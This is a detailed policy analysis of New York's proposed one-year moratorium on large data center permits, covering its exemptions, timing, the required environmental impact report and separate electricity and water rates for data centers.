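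Two weeks later, TeraWulf told the town planning board that it planned to use up to 700,000 gallons of lake water a day for cooling in very hot weather, according to *Reject the Development of an AI Data Center on Cayuga Lake*, an Action Network petition by the project's opponents. The amount is well within the permit's limit, but cooling is not one of the listed uses. If the company asked DEC to add cooling, it would be requesting a permit modification, which the freeze would not stop DEC from approving.

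John Dennis, who co-founded a local environmental group that opposes the project, told The Cornell Daily Sun that he was not very worried about the permit because Cayuga Operating Company could not legally transfer it to TeraWulf. However, the *Site Plan Application* submitted to the town names Cayuga Operating Company, which holds the permit, as the applicant. If the company remains the applicant, it might not need a transfer. The bill does not mention transfers, so if one were needed, the exemption would help only if DEC treated the change of holder as a modification or reissuance.

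In January, county legislators urged DEC to reject what they saw as a permit renewal and to require a new permit with a full environmental review, according to *Tompkins County urges state to block TeraWulf permit* (2026). Under the bill, whether DEC could approve the request during the freeze would depend on whether it was for a renewal or a new permit. The distinction is not always clear. DEC's spokesperson called the April approval a "new permit", and DEC's procedures allow it to treat a request for a major change as a new application. The bill does not specify whether such a request would still count as a modification.

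However, TeraWulf would need other approvals to build the data center, and it cannot get them by amending the water permit. According to the *Full Environmental Assessment Form*, construction would disturb about 43 acres and remove 2.3 acres of wetlands, so the company would need new stormwater coverage and probably new wetlands approvals. TeraWulf has also added six 2,500-kilowatt diesel generators to its plans, according to Action Network, and their tanks would almost certainly need a fuel registration.

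Kerri Langlais, TeraWulf's chief strategy officer, told the Rochester Beacon that the company is also considering generating power at the site (*Data center opponents see executive order as partial win*, 2026). A gas plant large enough to run the data center would need an air permit, which the freeze would block unless the site already had a permit that DEC was willing to amend.

### What counts as "commencing construction"

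The second exemption is more valuable to a developer than the first. The freeze does not apply to a large data center that has started construction by the effective date, so DEC can issue it entirely new permits during the freeze, such as an air permit it had never applied for. Hirschfeld treats the two exemptions as one, writing that projects already under construction could proceed because the freeze does not cover changes to earlier approvals, but the bill lists them separately.

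The bill does not define "commencing construction", and other rules that DEC and the courts might look to give different answers:

- DEC's general stormwater permit has the broadest definition. Construction activity begins when a builder first disturbs the soil, which includes clearing, grading and some demolition.
- Federal air-pollution rules have traditionally looked for physical work of a permanent kind, such as laying foundations or underground pipes.
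- New York courts use a stricter test when a town changes its zoning in the middle of a project. To keep the right to finish under the old rules, a developer generally needs a valid permit and must have done substantial work and spent substantial money in reliance on it.

Site clearing would count under the first definition but probably not under the other two. DEC might well choose the first, since it already uses it, and the exemption depends only on whether construction has commenced, not how far it has gotten. But the exemption is for "large data centers commencing construction", and a cleared site could just as easily be used for a warehouse. Pouring foundations would therefore be safer for a developer than relying on site clearing alone.

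The Lansing project probably would not qualify under any of these definitions. The company expected to begin the first phase, including demolition, in January 2026. But the planning board found its plans incomplete in April, and the site had no approved permits for the data center in July, according to The Cornell Daily Sun. The Town of Lansing Planning Board's (2026) minutes for 27 July still list the application's status as a topic, along with a possible town moratorium on AI projects.

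If the company demolished the coal plant's smokestack the day before Hochul signed the bill, it could argue that the demolition was the first step of its construction plan. DEC could reply that an owner might remove an old smokestack whatever it planned to build next, and that work on the data center itself had not started. Work done without the necessary approvals would be an even weaker basis for an exemption, because courts rarely reward a developer for breaking the rules.

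Hochul and the Legislature could add a definition if they negotiate changes to the bill. Gonzalez acknowledged during the Senate debate that she expected chapter amendments, according to Greenberg Traurig.

### Starting work before the governor signs

The bill does not stop a developer from starting construction now to qualify for the exemption. The cutoff is the date the bill takes effect, though the Legislature could have chosen the date it was introduced or passed. Developers have therefore had six months' warning, and they could even start on the day Hochul signs.

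Few developers are in a position to start work quickly. A developer must have stormwater coverage from DEC before disturbing an acre or more. State environmental review rules also prohibit physical work until a project's review is finished, and the town usually has to approve the site plan and issue a building permit. A company that has not done most of this by December cannot lawfully start within days. Since July, the governor's order has also held back many projects of 50 MW or more.

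The projects best placed to start early are between 20 and 50 MW and already have their local approvals. Suppose a 30 MW data center in Rockland County has an approved site plan and stormwater coverage but no air permit. If its owner pours the foundations a week before the bill becomes law, the project is exempt, and DEC can issue the air permit and fuel registration during the freeze. If the owner waits until a week after, DEC cannot issue either one until the freeze ends. (In both cases, the bill's separate public hearing rule would still apply, because it has no such exemptions.)

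### Expanding an existing data center

An existing data center could use the first exemption to change the permits it already has, for example to raise the emissions limit in its air permit so it can add generators. The exemption would not help with the new stormwater coverage that a new building on undeveloped land would usually need.

The second exemption might cover expansions of existing data centers, because commonly owned buildings at one site count as a single data center. A large data center already operating must have started construction before the effective date, so on a literal reading the freeze does not apply to it, however much it expands. The governor's order does not have this gap, because it covers the "construction or expansion" of data centers, according to *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026).

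Greenidge Generation, the cryptocurrency mine on Seneca Lake in that article, is a good test of these rules. It has renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and wants another 200 MW from the grid to become a data center. The mine has more than 20,000 computers, and mining machines typically draw around 3 kilowatts each, so its peak demand is probably about 60 MW, which would already make it a large data center under the bill. Vulcan could then argue that the 200 MW addition is part of a facility whose construction started years ago. In July, DEC told Misdary that it had received no new applications about the change from mining to data center operations.

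The literal reading, which lets existing data centers expand during the freeze, is the stronger one. The drafters knew how to write a rule for expansions, because the bill's section on host community benefits expressly covers an existing large data center that adds at least 20 MW. The freeze has no similar language. Opponents of this reading would say it defeats the purpose of the freeze, since a 20 MW site could add 500 MW during the year while a company starting from nothing could not build 20 MW. A court might avoid that result by asking when construction of the expansion began.

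The owner of a smaller data center that grew past the threshold would have a weaker claim to an exemption. If a 15 MW facility added another 15 MW, its owner could argue that construction had started years ago, but the facility was not a large data center then. DEC could reasonably decide that construction of a large data center started with the expansion, and refuse new permits for the expansion until the freeze ended.

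## When the freeze would start and end

The freeze would start on the day the bill becomes law and last one year. Section 12 of the bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, says the act will "take effect immediately". Section 31-0103 bars DEC from approving a large data center "prior to one year after the effective date". If Governor Hochul signs on 15 December 2026, DEC could start approving large data centers again on 15 December 2027. Its statewide report on data centers would be due six months later, on 15 June 2028.

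### The starting date

Neither the Legislature's vote on 4 June nor the order Hochul signed on 14 July started the bill's freeze. The Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* reported at the time of the order that she was still considering the bill.

The one-year freeze would start when the governor signed the bill, as Greenberg Traurig points out. If she let the bill become law without signing it, the freeze would start when her ten days to act ran out. If the Legislature overrode a veto, it would start when the second house voted to override.

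The freeze would last one year from the day Hochul signs the bill, so a later signature would delay it without shortening it. If she had signed on 5 June 2026, the freeze would have ended on 5 June 2027. If she signs on 31 December 2026, it will end on 31 December 2027. Until she signs, DEC can keep approving data centers of 20 to 50 MW, which are too small to be covered by the governor's order, and those approvals will remain valid after the bill becomes law.

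For bigger projects, a late signature means a longer wait, because the bill does not count time spent under the order toward its one-year freeze. If the order has held up permits for a 60 MW data center since July 2026 and Hochul signs the bill on 15 December, the project will have waited 17 months by the time DEC can approve it. She and the sponsors could avoid this with a chapter amendment that counts the year from 14 July.

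### The dates if Hochul signs on 15 December 2026

The table leaves out annual updates and the time that individual data centers get to comply with the efficiency goals.

| Deadline in the bill | Date | Duty or event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 15 March 2027 | PSC opens a proceeding on host community benefits |
| One year | 15 December 2027 | Freeze ends |
| One year | 15 December 2027 | State energy authority sets efficiency goals |
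| 18 months | 15 June 2028 | DEC issues the final environmental impact report |
| Fixed date | 1 June 2030 | Separate utility rates fully in place |
| Fixed year | 2030 | First renewable-power requirement begins |
| Fixed year | 2035 | Second renewable-power requirement begins |
| Fixed year | 2040 | Third renewable-power requirement begins |

The first four dates depend on when the bill becomes law. A later signature would leave utilities and data center owners less time to prepare for the fixed dates.

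Most of the bill's lasting rules would take full effect well after the freeze, so the next data centers could open before those rules fully apply. A developer that got its permits in December 2027 and took two years to build could open in late 2029, before both the first renewable-power requirement and the deadline for the separate utility rates. The PSC could put those rates in place sooner.

### When DEC could issue the first permits

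The last day of the freeze would be Tuesday 14 December 2027. DEC could issue permits the next day, but only to developers that had prepared for it.

For example, the owner of a 30 MW data center in Rockland County might apply for its DEC approvals in March 2027. DEC can review the applications during the freeze. The bill separately requires a public hearing at least three months before any approval, with 30 days' notice to residents. The owner would have to announce the hearing by 16 August and hold it by 15 September for DEC to be able to issue the stormwater, air and fuel storage approvals together on 15 December, the first possible day. That is six months before DEC's report would be due.

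The hearing rule could also delay approvals beyond the year. DEC and the PSC are supposed to set requirements for these hearings, but the bill gives them no deadline. If they had set none by September 2027, the owner could hold a hearing anyway and argue that it had met every existing requirement. If DEC disagreed, or worried that opponents would challenge the permits in court, the owner would have to wait for the requirements, hold another hearing and then wait three more months.

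DEC would probably have more applications ready for a decision in December 2027 than in an ordinary month, because developers could spend the whole year preparing them. The six months between the end of the freeze and the report's deadline could therefore be unusually busy for approvals.

### Whether the report could be ready in time

The 18-month limit is a maximum, so DEC could finish the report before the freeze ended. It would have to work quickly, because the bill requires it to post a draft, take public comments for at least 120 days and hold hearings in at least five regions of the state before issuing the final version.

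DEC would have to post the draft by about 17 August 2027, eight months after the bill became law, for the comment period to finish within the freeze. That would leave no time to answer the comments. If DEC wanted two months to answer them, it would have to post the draft by about 17 June, which would leave only six months for the research and writing.

Six months is very little time to study the power, water and pollution of every data center of 1 MW or more in the state. DEC might save some time by reusing data from the separate environmental review that Hochul's July order requires. But the bill gives DEC no reason to hurry, because the agency can finish after the freeze ends and still meet the 18-month deadline.

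DEC could post the draft study after the freeze had ended, so the first data centers could get their permits before the public had seen any version of it. To allow 120 days for comments before 15 June 2028, DEC would have to post the draft by 16 February 2028, two months after permits could resume. It would need to post somewhat earlier to leave time for revisions, but a draft posted in mid-January would still meet the deadline.

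### If the report is late or early

The freeze would last a year regardless of when DEC finished the report. DEC could approve large data centers from December 2027 even if the report took until 2029, and finishing it early, say in September 2027, would not let developers get approval before December.

The report could well be late. New York's 2019 climate law required DEC to issue regulations on greenhouse gas emissions by January 2024. DEC missed that deadline, and in October 2025 a state judge ordered it to issue them. Environmental groups could bring a similar lawsuit over a late data center report. A court might then order DEC to finish the report, but the bill gives it no basis for extending the freeze.

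The state also would not have to adopt new environmental rules before permits resumed. The report must "recommend new legislation and regulations as appropriate", but neither the Legislature nor DEC would have to act on the recommendations.

If the Legislature did want to act, the timing would be poor. The Senate passed the bill on 4 June, which the Buffalo public broadcaster BTPM (2026) reported was the last day of the Senate's 2026 calendar. If the 2028 session also ends in early June, a report issued on 15 June would arrive just after legislators had gone home. They would normally return in January 2029, nearly 13 months after the end of the freeze. DEC could adopt some regulations without the Legislature, but state law generally requires at least 60 days of public comment on a proposed rule, in addition to the time needed to write it.

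Extending the freeze would take a new law. Legislators would normally have to pass it by June 2027, because their next regular session would not begin until January 2028, after the freeze had ended. They would probably not have seen a draft of the report by that June. They could return for a special session in the fall, but they seldom do.

### Should the freeze last until the report is done?

The bill requires a review of data centers, but it does not require DEC to finish that review before approving more of them. Supporters have mostly described the freeze as a chance to study data centers first. In Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*, Liz Moran, the environmental law group's New York policy advocate, praised the Legislature for moving to "hit the pause button and conduct a thoughtful review" before New York had the same regrets she sees in other states.

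The backers of the earlier moratorium bill, S9144, wanted to tie the freeze more closely to the state's review. Food & Water Watch's *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026) described the bill as a pause "pending statewide environmental review". By June, according to Food & Water Watch, the bill's supporters were asking for a three-year pause, a full assessment of costs and impacts, and a requirement that the state write regulations. Senator Liz Krueger, who introduced S9144 with Kelles, said in Yonkers Times' *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for Data Center Moratorium Bill* that "regulators and lawmakers need time to develop comprehensive policy solutions".

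One year is too short by Krueger's standard. The state would need time to finish the study and then turn it into rules, and the freeze might end before the study is done. An 18-month study would have fit easily inside a three-year freeze, so the mismatch may be a side effect of the compromise that cut the freeze to one year.

Supporters do not seem to have publicly criticized the six-month gap itself. State Senator Jeremy Zellner spoke near the site of a proposed data center in the Town of Tonawanda the day after the vote. He told BTPM that he had hoped for a longer pause but that this one would allow time to study the environmental impact. He is right that DEC could do much of the work in a year, but it would not have to finish by then.

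The gap matters most for the report's recommendations about where to build, because the state could not easily move a data center that turned out to be too close to homes, or restore the farmland under it. The state could still require quieter cooling equipment or cleaner generators at a data center that already had its permits, although changes usually cost more after construction.

One argument for a fixed end date is that developers could plan around it. They can arrange financing and contracts for a project that has to wait until 15 December 2027, but planning is much harder when the freeze ends whenever a state agency finishes a report, especially if the agency has a record of missing deadlines. Tying the end to the report would also let a governor who opposed data centers keep them out by leaving the report unfinished.

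Opponents of the freeze have not made this argument directly, since they would rather have no freeze, but their objections support it. Nadeau, the pipe trades leader, told Inside Climate News that the 12-month freeze "doesn't make any sense", and making its end depend on the report would probably add at least six months. The freeze would end on a known date and exempt projects already under construction, so Lexington Institute's *Gov. Hochul’s Data Center Moratorium Veto Deliberations* overstates its effect in claiming that the bill "would effectively prevent New York from getting any new data centers". A more plausible worry is that a company choosing a site in 2027 would pick another state rather than wait, and a freeze with no fixed end would make that more likely.

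A short freeze may also be safer in court. In 2002 the US Supreme Court rejected landowners' claim that the government owed them compensation for a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe. But the court suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. The bill's freeze is milder, because owners could still use their land for something other than a large data center, so even an 18-month version would probably survive a similar challenge.

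The Legislature could have addressed both sides' concerns by ending the freeze when DEC issued the final report or after two years, whichever came first. Developers would have known the maximum wait, and DEC would usually have finished the study before approving anything. A simpler change would be to lengthen the freeze to 18 months, so that it ended on the day the report was due. Either change could go into a chapter amendment, but Hochul would have to agree to a longer freeze than the one now awaiting her decision.

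## The environmental impact report the state would have to write

Section 31-0107 of the bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, would require DEC to write an "environmental impact report on data center development in this state." The report would cover every data center with a peak demand of 1 MW or more, plus proposed and expected ones. DEC would have 18 months to write it, six months longer than the freeze lasts. The bill lists in detail what DEC must measure, but it does not require data center owners to supply any of that information.

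DEC would have to consult the Department of Public Service, NYISO, the Department of Health and the Environmental Facilities Corporation, but none of them could veto the report. The Department of Health could advise on the effects on people living nearby. The Environmental Facilities Corporation, a state authority that finances water and sewer projects, knows what those systems cost to expand.

The bill sets aside no money for the report. Its other sections require large data centers to pay the PSC's costs in setting rates and community benefits, but not DEC's costs in writing the report.

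### The nine subjects

| Subject | What DEC would have to report |
| --- | --- |
| Data centers in the state | Number, acreage, location, and average and peak load; active proposals; expected growth |
| Electricity | Amount used; generation sources; discounted or subsidized power and the size of the discounts |
| Water | Amount used for cooling and its sources; daily use; amounts withdrawn, discharged and evaporated; temperature at withdrawal and discharge; effects on public water systems and bills |
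| Land | Total acreage; effects on farmland, including the best soils; reuse of underused public sites |
| Pollution | Greenhouse gases, air pollutants and water pollution from each data center; noise out to half a mile; possible health effects |
| Electronic waste | Volume by type; disposal and recycling methods |
| Disadvantaged communities and indigenous nations | Health effects and pollution within ten miles of a data center |
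| Existing law | Statutes and regulations on data centers' environmental effects |
| Public money | State and local tax breaks and other public funds that data centers receive |

DEC would also have to project many of these figures for proposed data centers and future growth.

The list leaves out household electric bills, one of the main complaints about data centers. The New York State Senate's printed text of the earlier moratorium bill, S9144, would have required DEC to study the effect on electric and gas rates for each class of customer, along with grid reliability. The combined bill kept the required study of water bills but dropped the one on electric bills. The drafters may have thought that the bill's separate utility rates would address the problem, but utilities would have until 2030 to put those rates fully in place. DEC could still study electric bills, because the list is "not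 limited to" the subjects it names.

Business groups also object that the report would leave out economic development. The Business Council of New York State's *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*, a memo opposing the bill, calls it a "limited, one-sided review" for this reason. The criticism is mostly fair, because DEC would have to add up the tax breaks data centers receive but not the jobs they create or the taxes they pay. The report could therefore give the public cost of a data center without the public benefit.

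### Counting data centers and their electricity

No state agency publishes a complete list of New York's data centers. Commercial directories list more than a hundred, but they rely largely on what owners advertise and often leave out power demand. Utilities such as Con Edison and National Grid know how much power each customer draws, but they may not know which customers are data centers, especially if one occupies a few floors of an office tower. They also generally keep individual customers' usage confidential. But the PSC can order the utilities it regulates to report this information, so DEC's best way to get it is through the Department of Public Service.

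NYISO's queue is the main official record of proposals. It grew from six large projects totaling 1,045 MW in 2022 to 51 totaling 12,670 MW by May 2026, according to the Regional Plan Association's *Reviewing NYISO's Power Trends Report*. The May total is about 40% of the state's actual peak demand in 2025, which NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026) puts at 31,405 MW. But the queue includes factories and misses many smaller data centers, and NYISO MMU writes that the grid operator "has no way of predicting" how many of the projects developers will build. DEC's projections would depend heavily on how many projects it assumed would go ahead.

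There is no official figure for how much electricity New York's data centers use. The closest is NYISO's forecast for large loads, which also covers chip factories. Modo Energy (2026), an analytics company, reports it as 3.7 million megawatt-hours in 2025, 15.1 million in 2030 and 19.3 million by the mid-2030s. The 2025 figure equals an average draw of about 420 MW. The 500 MW of large loads added in the past decade would use roughly that much, so the figure probably leaves out most of the older data centers in and around New York City.

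The bill does not specify how DEC should identify the generation sources, and the result depends partly on the method because power from every plant mixes on the grid. The operator of a data center near the hydroelectric dam at Massena could reasonably say that it runs on hydropower. But if DEC counted the plants that had to run more because of the data center, it would often list gas plants farther away.

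Discounted power should be easier to trace. The New York Power Authority's trustees publicly approve its allocations of cheap hydropower, including those for Yahoo's data center in Lockport. The PSC approves the discounted rates that private utilities offer, but it does not publish how much each customer saves.

### Water, land and electronic waste

DEC already has good records on data centers that draw their own water, because holders of its water withdrawal permits must report each year how much they withdraw. If TeraWulf's project in Lansing goes ahead using lake water, DEC will know how much the project takes.

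A data center on city water is harder to track, because the local water department has the meter readings and DEC generally sees only the total for the whole system. The amounts can be large. Evaporating about 390 gallons of water removes one megawatt-hour of heat. A 20 MW data center that ran at full power and got rid of all its heat this way would evaporate about 190,000 gallons a day, nearly twice the 100,000 gallons at which it would need a DEC permit to use a lake. (Many data centers use far less, particularly in winter or if they cool with air.)

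DEC's permits for releasing cooling water into a lake or river usually require temperature readings, but a data center that sends its water to a city sewer might not record the temperature. If a facility measures both its water intake and its discharge, DEC could estimate evaporation by subtracting the discharge from the intake.

Land is one of the easier subjects to cover. Local assessors have the acreage of every property, so DEC would mainly need to find out which properties contain data centers. New York grades its farm soils from 1 to 10 by productivity, and existing soil maps show where the top four grades are. The bill does not require DEC to consult the Department of Agriculture and Markets, which maintains the grades, but DEC could still do so.

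The data on electronic waste are much worse. Recyclers report to DEC under a state law aimed mainly at household electronics, and their reports do not show how much of the waste came from data centers. Data center operators know what they throw out but have no general duty to report it to the state.

The published estimates are not much help either. According to S9144, the AI boom would generate up to 5 million tons of electronic waste a year by 2030. That figure seems to come from a 2024 paper in *Nature Computational Science* by Peng Wang and colleagues, which projected a total of 1.2 to 5 million tons worldwide from 2020 to 2030. If so, the bill presented a ten-year total as an annual figure. Even the correct figure is global and doesn't show how much of the waste would come from New York.

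### Air pollution and noise

The report would have to include the greenhouse gases "emitted by each existing data center", and the total would depend on whether DEC counted the power plants that supply the data centers. Suppose a 30 MW data center uses 80% of its peak power on average. If gas plants generated all of its electricity, they would emit about 84,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Its 12 backup generators, tested at full power for 20 hours a year, would emit about 430 tons. A literal reading of "emitted by" would count only the generators and leave out more than 99% of the total. DEC would probably include the power plants, since the report is meant to measure the effects of data centers, but the wording could be disputed.

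For other air pollutants, DEC's permit files show how much a site's generators are allowed to emit, which is usually far more than they actually emit. Only the largest sources report actual emissions every year. DEC could estimate emissions from the other sources using operators' records of fuel use or running hours.

The bill calls for the noise level of each data center "at regular intervals beginning at the property line" and extending half a mile, but no one has this data. If DEC took readings every 500 feet in four directions, it would need 24 for each data center, or 2,400 for a hundred of them. It would probably have to repeat some at night, when neighbors notice the noise most. In Manhattan, traffic would drown out most of the noise from a data center. DEC could take readings from public streets without the owner's permission. Computer modeling would be cheaper, but it works best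 with details of the cooling equipment that only the owner has.

### Nearby communities and public money

DEC would have to assess the effects on any disadvantaged community, and on any federally or state-recognized indigenous nation, within ten miles of a data center. The state already has a map of disadvantaged communities, which it defines by income, health, pollution and other measures.

The Business Council of New York State calls the ten-mile radius "arbitrary" and points out that state law already requires agencies to consider disadvantaged communities in project reviews. The radius does look too wide for many purposes. It covers 314 square miles, slightly more than the land area of New York City, and most people inside it would never hear the data center or breathe much of its exhaust. But existing reviews usually cover one project at a time. A statewide report could show where several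 data centers affect the same neighborhoods, which is hard to see from individual applications.

The records on local tax breaks are fairly good. Most of these breaks come from industrial development agencies, local bodies that can exempt a project from property, sales and mortgage taxes. The agencies report each project's exemptions to the state every year, and the bill requires DEC to work with the Authorities Budget Office, which oversees them. That should make the $77 million in subsidies for JPMorgan's data center in Orangeburg easy to find.

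The state's own sales tax exemption for data center equipment is less transparent because tax secrecy rules generally prevent the Tax Department from revealing how much any one company saved. DEC could probably publish only a statewide estimate.

### Getting information from companies

The bill gives DEC no new power to demand records and sets no penalty for a company that ignores a request. DEC can use its existing powers, such as requiring relevant information from permit applicants and inspecting suspected sources of pollution. Those powers would help with air and water, but they seem unlikely to cover old servers or average electric load.

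A developer that wants a permit when the freeze ends has good reason to cooperate with DEC. A company that has run a 5 MW data center for ten years and needs nothing from DEC has much less reason, and may regard its power use as a trade secret. DEC would therefore probably have detailed figures for proposed data centers but only rough estimates for many existing ones.

The Legislature had other models. An earlier bill, S9960, as printed by the New York State Senate, included data center disclosure reports with annual updates. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06394* (2025) summarizes a later bill that would have required operators to report their energy and water use every year. That bill also had a one-third energy requirement for 2030, much like the renewable-power rule in the combined bill. The final text omits the disclosure reports, but a short chapter amendment could restore them.

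### Public comments and hearings

DEC would have to take comments on the draft for at least 120 days and hold in-person hearings in at least five of nine regions: New York City, Long Island, the Capital Region/Hudson Valley, the North Country, the Mohawk Valley, the Southern Tier, the Finger Lakes, central New York, and western New York.

S9144 would have required a hearing in all nine regions. Under the combined bill, DEC could choose which five regions get one, and it could skip a region with several proposed data centers. The Capital Region and Hudson Valley count as one region, so a hearing in Albany would satisfy the rule for Rockland County, more than 100 miles south.

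These terms are still more generous than those of the current state review. The study under the governor's order began with a 30-day comment period on its scope and no hearings. In October, 56 legislators cited the bill in asking for 120 days and five hearings, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026).

The bill does not expressly require DEC to respond to the comments. DEC could issue a final report almost the same as the draft, as long as it had waited the 120 days and held the hearings.

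### Who would act on the recommendations

The bill names three aims for the laws and regulations DEC recommends: minimizing pollution, minimizing water use, and avoiding new or added burdens on disadvantaged communities. These are some recommendations the report might make, with the bodies that would have to adopt them:

| Possible recommendation | Who would have to act |
| --- | --- |
| Stricter emissions limits for backup generators | DEC, by adopting a regulation |
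| Withdrawal permits for facilities able to take less than 100,000 gallons a day | The Legislature, because the threshold is in state law |
| A statewide noise limit for data centers | Probably the Legislature, though towns can already set their own |
| Keeping data centers off the best farmland | Local governments through zoning, or the Legislature |
| Ending the sales tax exemption for data center equipment | The Legislature |
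| Changing how utilities charge data centers | The PSC |

None of these bodies would have to act, not even DEC on its own recommendations.

S9144 was much stricter. It would have required DEC to issue regulations informed by the study, no sooner than three years after the bill took effect, and would have barred new permits until at least 90 days after DEC issued them.

### Whether it is a generic environmental impact statement

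The report would not have the legal force of a generic environmental impact statement, despite the similar name. (The name is also confusing because California uses "environmental impact report" for its own legally required reviews.)

New York's State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of a decision before they make it. If a project or policy could do significant environmental harm, the agency in charge prepares an environmental impact statement. The statement must compare alternatives, and the final version must respond to substantive comments. Before approving anything, the agency must make written findings that its choice avoids or minimizes the harm as far as practicable. Opponents can ask a court to overturn an approval if the agency skipped a step.

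A generic statement applies this process to a whole policy or group of projects. It can set conditions that later projects must meet to avoid further study. Suppose a generic statement and its findings covered data centers that used little water and kept noise below a set level at the nearest home. A 30 MW data center in Rockland County that met all the conditions might need no further SEQRA review. If the project raised a significant problem the statement had not covered, such as damage to a wetland, the agency would have to study that problem in a supplement.

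The bill's report would not be tied to any decision, so DEC would not have to compare alternatives or make findings. The Rockland County project would need its own environmental review whatever the report concluded, and DEC could not deny it a permit just because the report was critical of data centers. The town could use the report's noise readings as evidence but would not have to follow its recommendations. The report would also be hard to challenge in court over, say, a mistake in the water figures, because courts usually want to see a decision with a concrete effect.

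The earlier bill, S9144, called for a "generic environmental impact statement" prepared "pursuant to article eight", the part of the Environmental Conservation Law that contains SEQRA. The combined bill kept much of S9144's list of subjects but dropped both phrases.

This is only partly a loss for opponents of data centers, since a generic statement can make later approvals faster. The bill's report also has the advantage of a fixed list of subjects. An agency preparing a generic statement first decides its scope, and Kelles warned in the New York State Senate release that questions left out of the scope "may never receive the scrutiny they deserve." Earthjustice's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026) describes a letter in which 24 groups raised the same worry about the governor's study. They said the draft scope focused too much on grid connections, and they asked for defined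 roles for DEC and the Department of Health. According to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), the draft includes water, noise, farmland and public health, so the dispute is partly about how thoroughly the state will study them. The bill would require DEC to cover these subjects even if it preferred a narrower report.

DEC could also choose to follow SEQRA's procedures for the report. This would take more work but could help later, because a major new regulation on data centers might need its own environmental impact statement.

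## Separate electricity and water rates for large data centers

Sections 3 to 5 of the bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, would give large data centers their own rates for electricity, gas and water. The rates would have to cover everything a utility spends to serve the data centers, plus any rise in energy prices that the data centers cause. They would have to be in place by 1 June 2030. The law already lets the PSC approve separate rates for a group like this, so the main change is that the bill would require the PSC to do so.

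### How customers share a utility's costs

An electric bill in New York has two main parts. The supply charge pays for the electricity itself, which utilities mostly buy at wholesale and pass on without a markup. The delivery charge pays for the wires, the substations and the people who maintain them.

To set delivery rates, the PSC first decides how much money the utility needs in a year. The total includes operating costs, taxes, the gradual write-off of equipment, and a return for the investors who funded it. The PSC then divides the total among service classifications, which are groups of customers who pay under the same rates and terms, such as households or large factories. A group's share depends mostly on how much power it uses, especially at the busiest hours, and how many customers it has.

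A data center can raise other customers' delivery rates if the utility has to strengthen the wider grid to serve it and spreads the cost among all customers. Rates can rise more if the data center never opens, because the utility still has to pay for what it built. This problem is common enough that the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission surveyed other states' solutions in its *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026). Supply charges can rise too, since more demand means running more expensive power plants.

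New York already has some protection against the first problem. Under the "beneficiary pays" principle, new customers pay for grid upgrades that directly benefit them, according to the New York Public Service Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026). A utility must connect a building within 100 feet of its lines, but the commission can make a customer farther away pay for materials and installation. The principle works well for a line that serves one data center but less well for a substation 20 miles away that serves a whole county, and it doesn't affect supply prices.

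NYISO (2025) told federal regulators that its study of a large project's effect on the grid is non-binding, and that the developer and the local transmission company settle the cost of upgrades in their own agreement.

### What large data centers would have to pay for

The bill would require each electric and gas company, and each municipality that supplies either service, to file a separate classification for large data centers. It would cover existing facilities of 20 MW or more as well as new ones. At a minimum, the new rates would have to:

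- recover all the costs of serving large data centers, including upgrades, administration and operations
- recover the investors' return on that spending
- repay the PSC, its staff and affected municipalities for the work of setting up the rates
- repay the PSC and its staff for running the bill's separate program of host community benefits
- protect other customers from "risks and impacts", including increases in surcharges and fixed charges

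Greenberg Traurig includes DEC among the agencies that data centers would repay. This seems to be a mistake, because "the department" in the Public Service Law means the Department of Public Service.

The rule on fixed charges is badly worded. It calls for "no increases" in charges unrelated to energy use. Read strictly, it would stop a utility from raising households' basic monthly charge even to pay for storm repairs. The more sensible reading is that it bars only increases caused by large data centers, since the rule is about protecting other customers from such increases.

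The bill's wording on upgrades also leaves unclear who pays for shared equipment. Suppose a data center needs a new substation now, and the surrounding town would have needed one by 2033 anyway. The bill makes large data centers pay all the costs "necessary" to serve them, which could mean the whole substation. But it also requires the rates to be "just and reasonable", so the PSC could probably charge the town for the part it uses.

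The water rules are nearly identical to the electricity rules, but they would make a bigger change to who sets rates. A village board normally sets its own water rates without the PSC. Under the bill, every municipal water system would have to file a large data center classification with the PSC, apparently even if it had no data center and no prospect of one.

### An illustrative $100 million upgrade

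Suppose a utility with one million customers spends $100 million on a grid upgrade for a new 100 MW data center. The upgrade costs $10 million a year in depreciation, investor returns, taxes and maintenance.

| Who pays | Each other customer, per year | Large data centers, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All one million customers equally | $10 | $10 for each data center |
| The large data center class alone | $0 | $10 million in total |

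Utilities do not divide costs equally per customer. If this utility divided the $10 million in proportion to electricity use, and its other customers used 20 million megawatt-hours a year, the data center would pay about $340,000. The others would still pay an average of $9.66.

Few households would notice the $10 a year, which is less than a dollar a month. But the cost recurs for decades, and a utility that built ten such upgrades would add $100 a year to the average bill.

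For the data center, $10 million is significant but affordable. If its power use averages 80% of its peak, the upgrade adds about $14 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, or 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a 20 MW data center paying for the same upgrade alone, it would add about $71 per megawatt-hour, which could double the cost of its power.

### A class with one or two members

Most utilities would have only a few large data centers, and some would have one or none. The bill requires the costs to stay within the class but does not specify how its members should divide them.

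Suppose a 30 MW cryptocurrency mine has run for years without needing any upgrades, and a 300 MW data center then joins the class and needs the $100 million upgrade. If the two split the cost by peak demand, the mine pays about $910,000 a year for equipment it does not need. The PSC could avoid this by billing the data center for the upgrade and splitting only shared costs between the two. The bill does not seem to prevent that.

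Conversely, the first data center to arrive might pay for an upgrade that later ones use for free. New York has already dealt with this problem for small energy projects such as solar farms. Under a program called Cost Sharing 2.0, these projects share the cost of a substantial upgrade instead of leaving it all to the "first mover", according to the New York Public Service Commission. The same approach could work for data centers.

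A data center that closes is harder to deal with, because if it was the only member of its class, nobody is left in the class to pay. In the $100 million example, if the utility writes off the upgrade evenly over 40 years and the data center closes after five, $87.5 million is left to write off. The utility would then ask the PSC to let it collect that money from its other customers, and the PSC would have to decide whether they or the utility's shareholders should pay.

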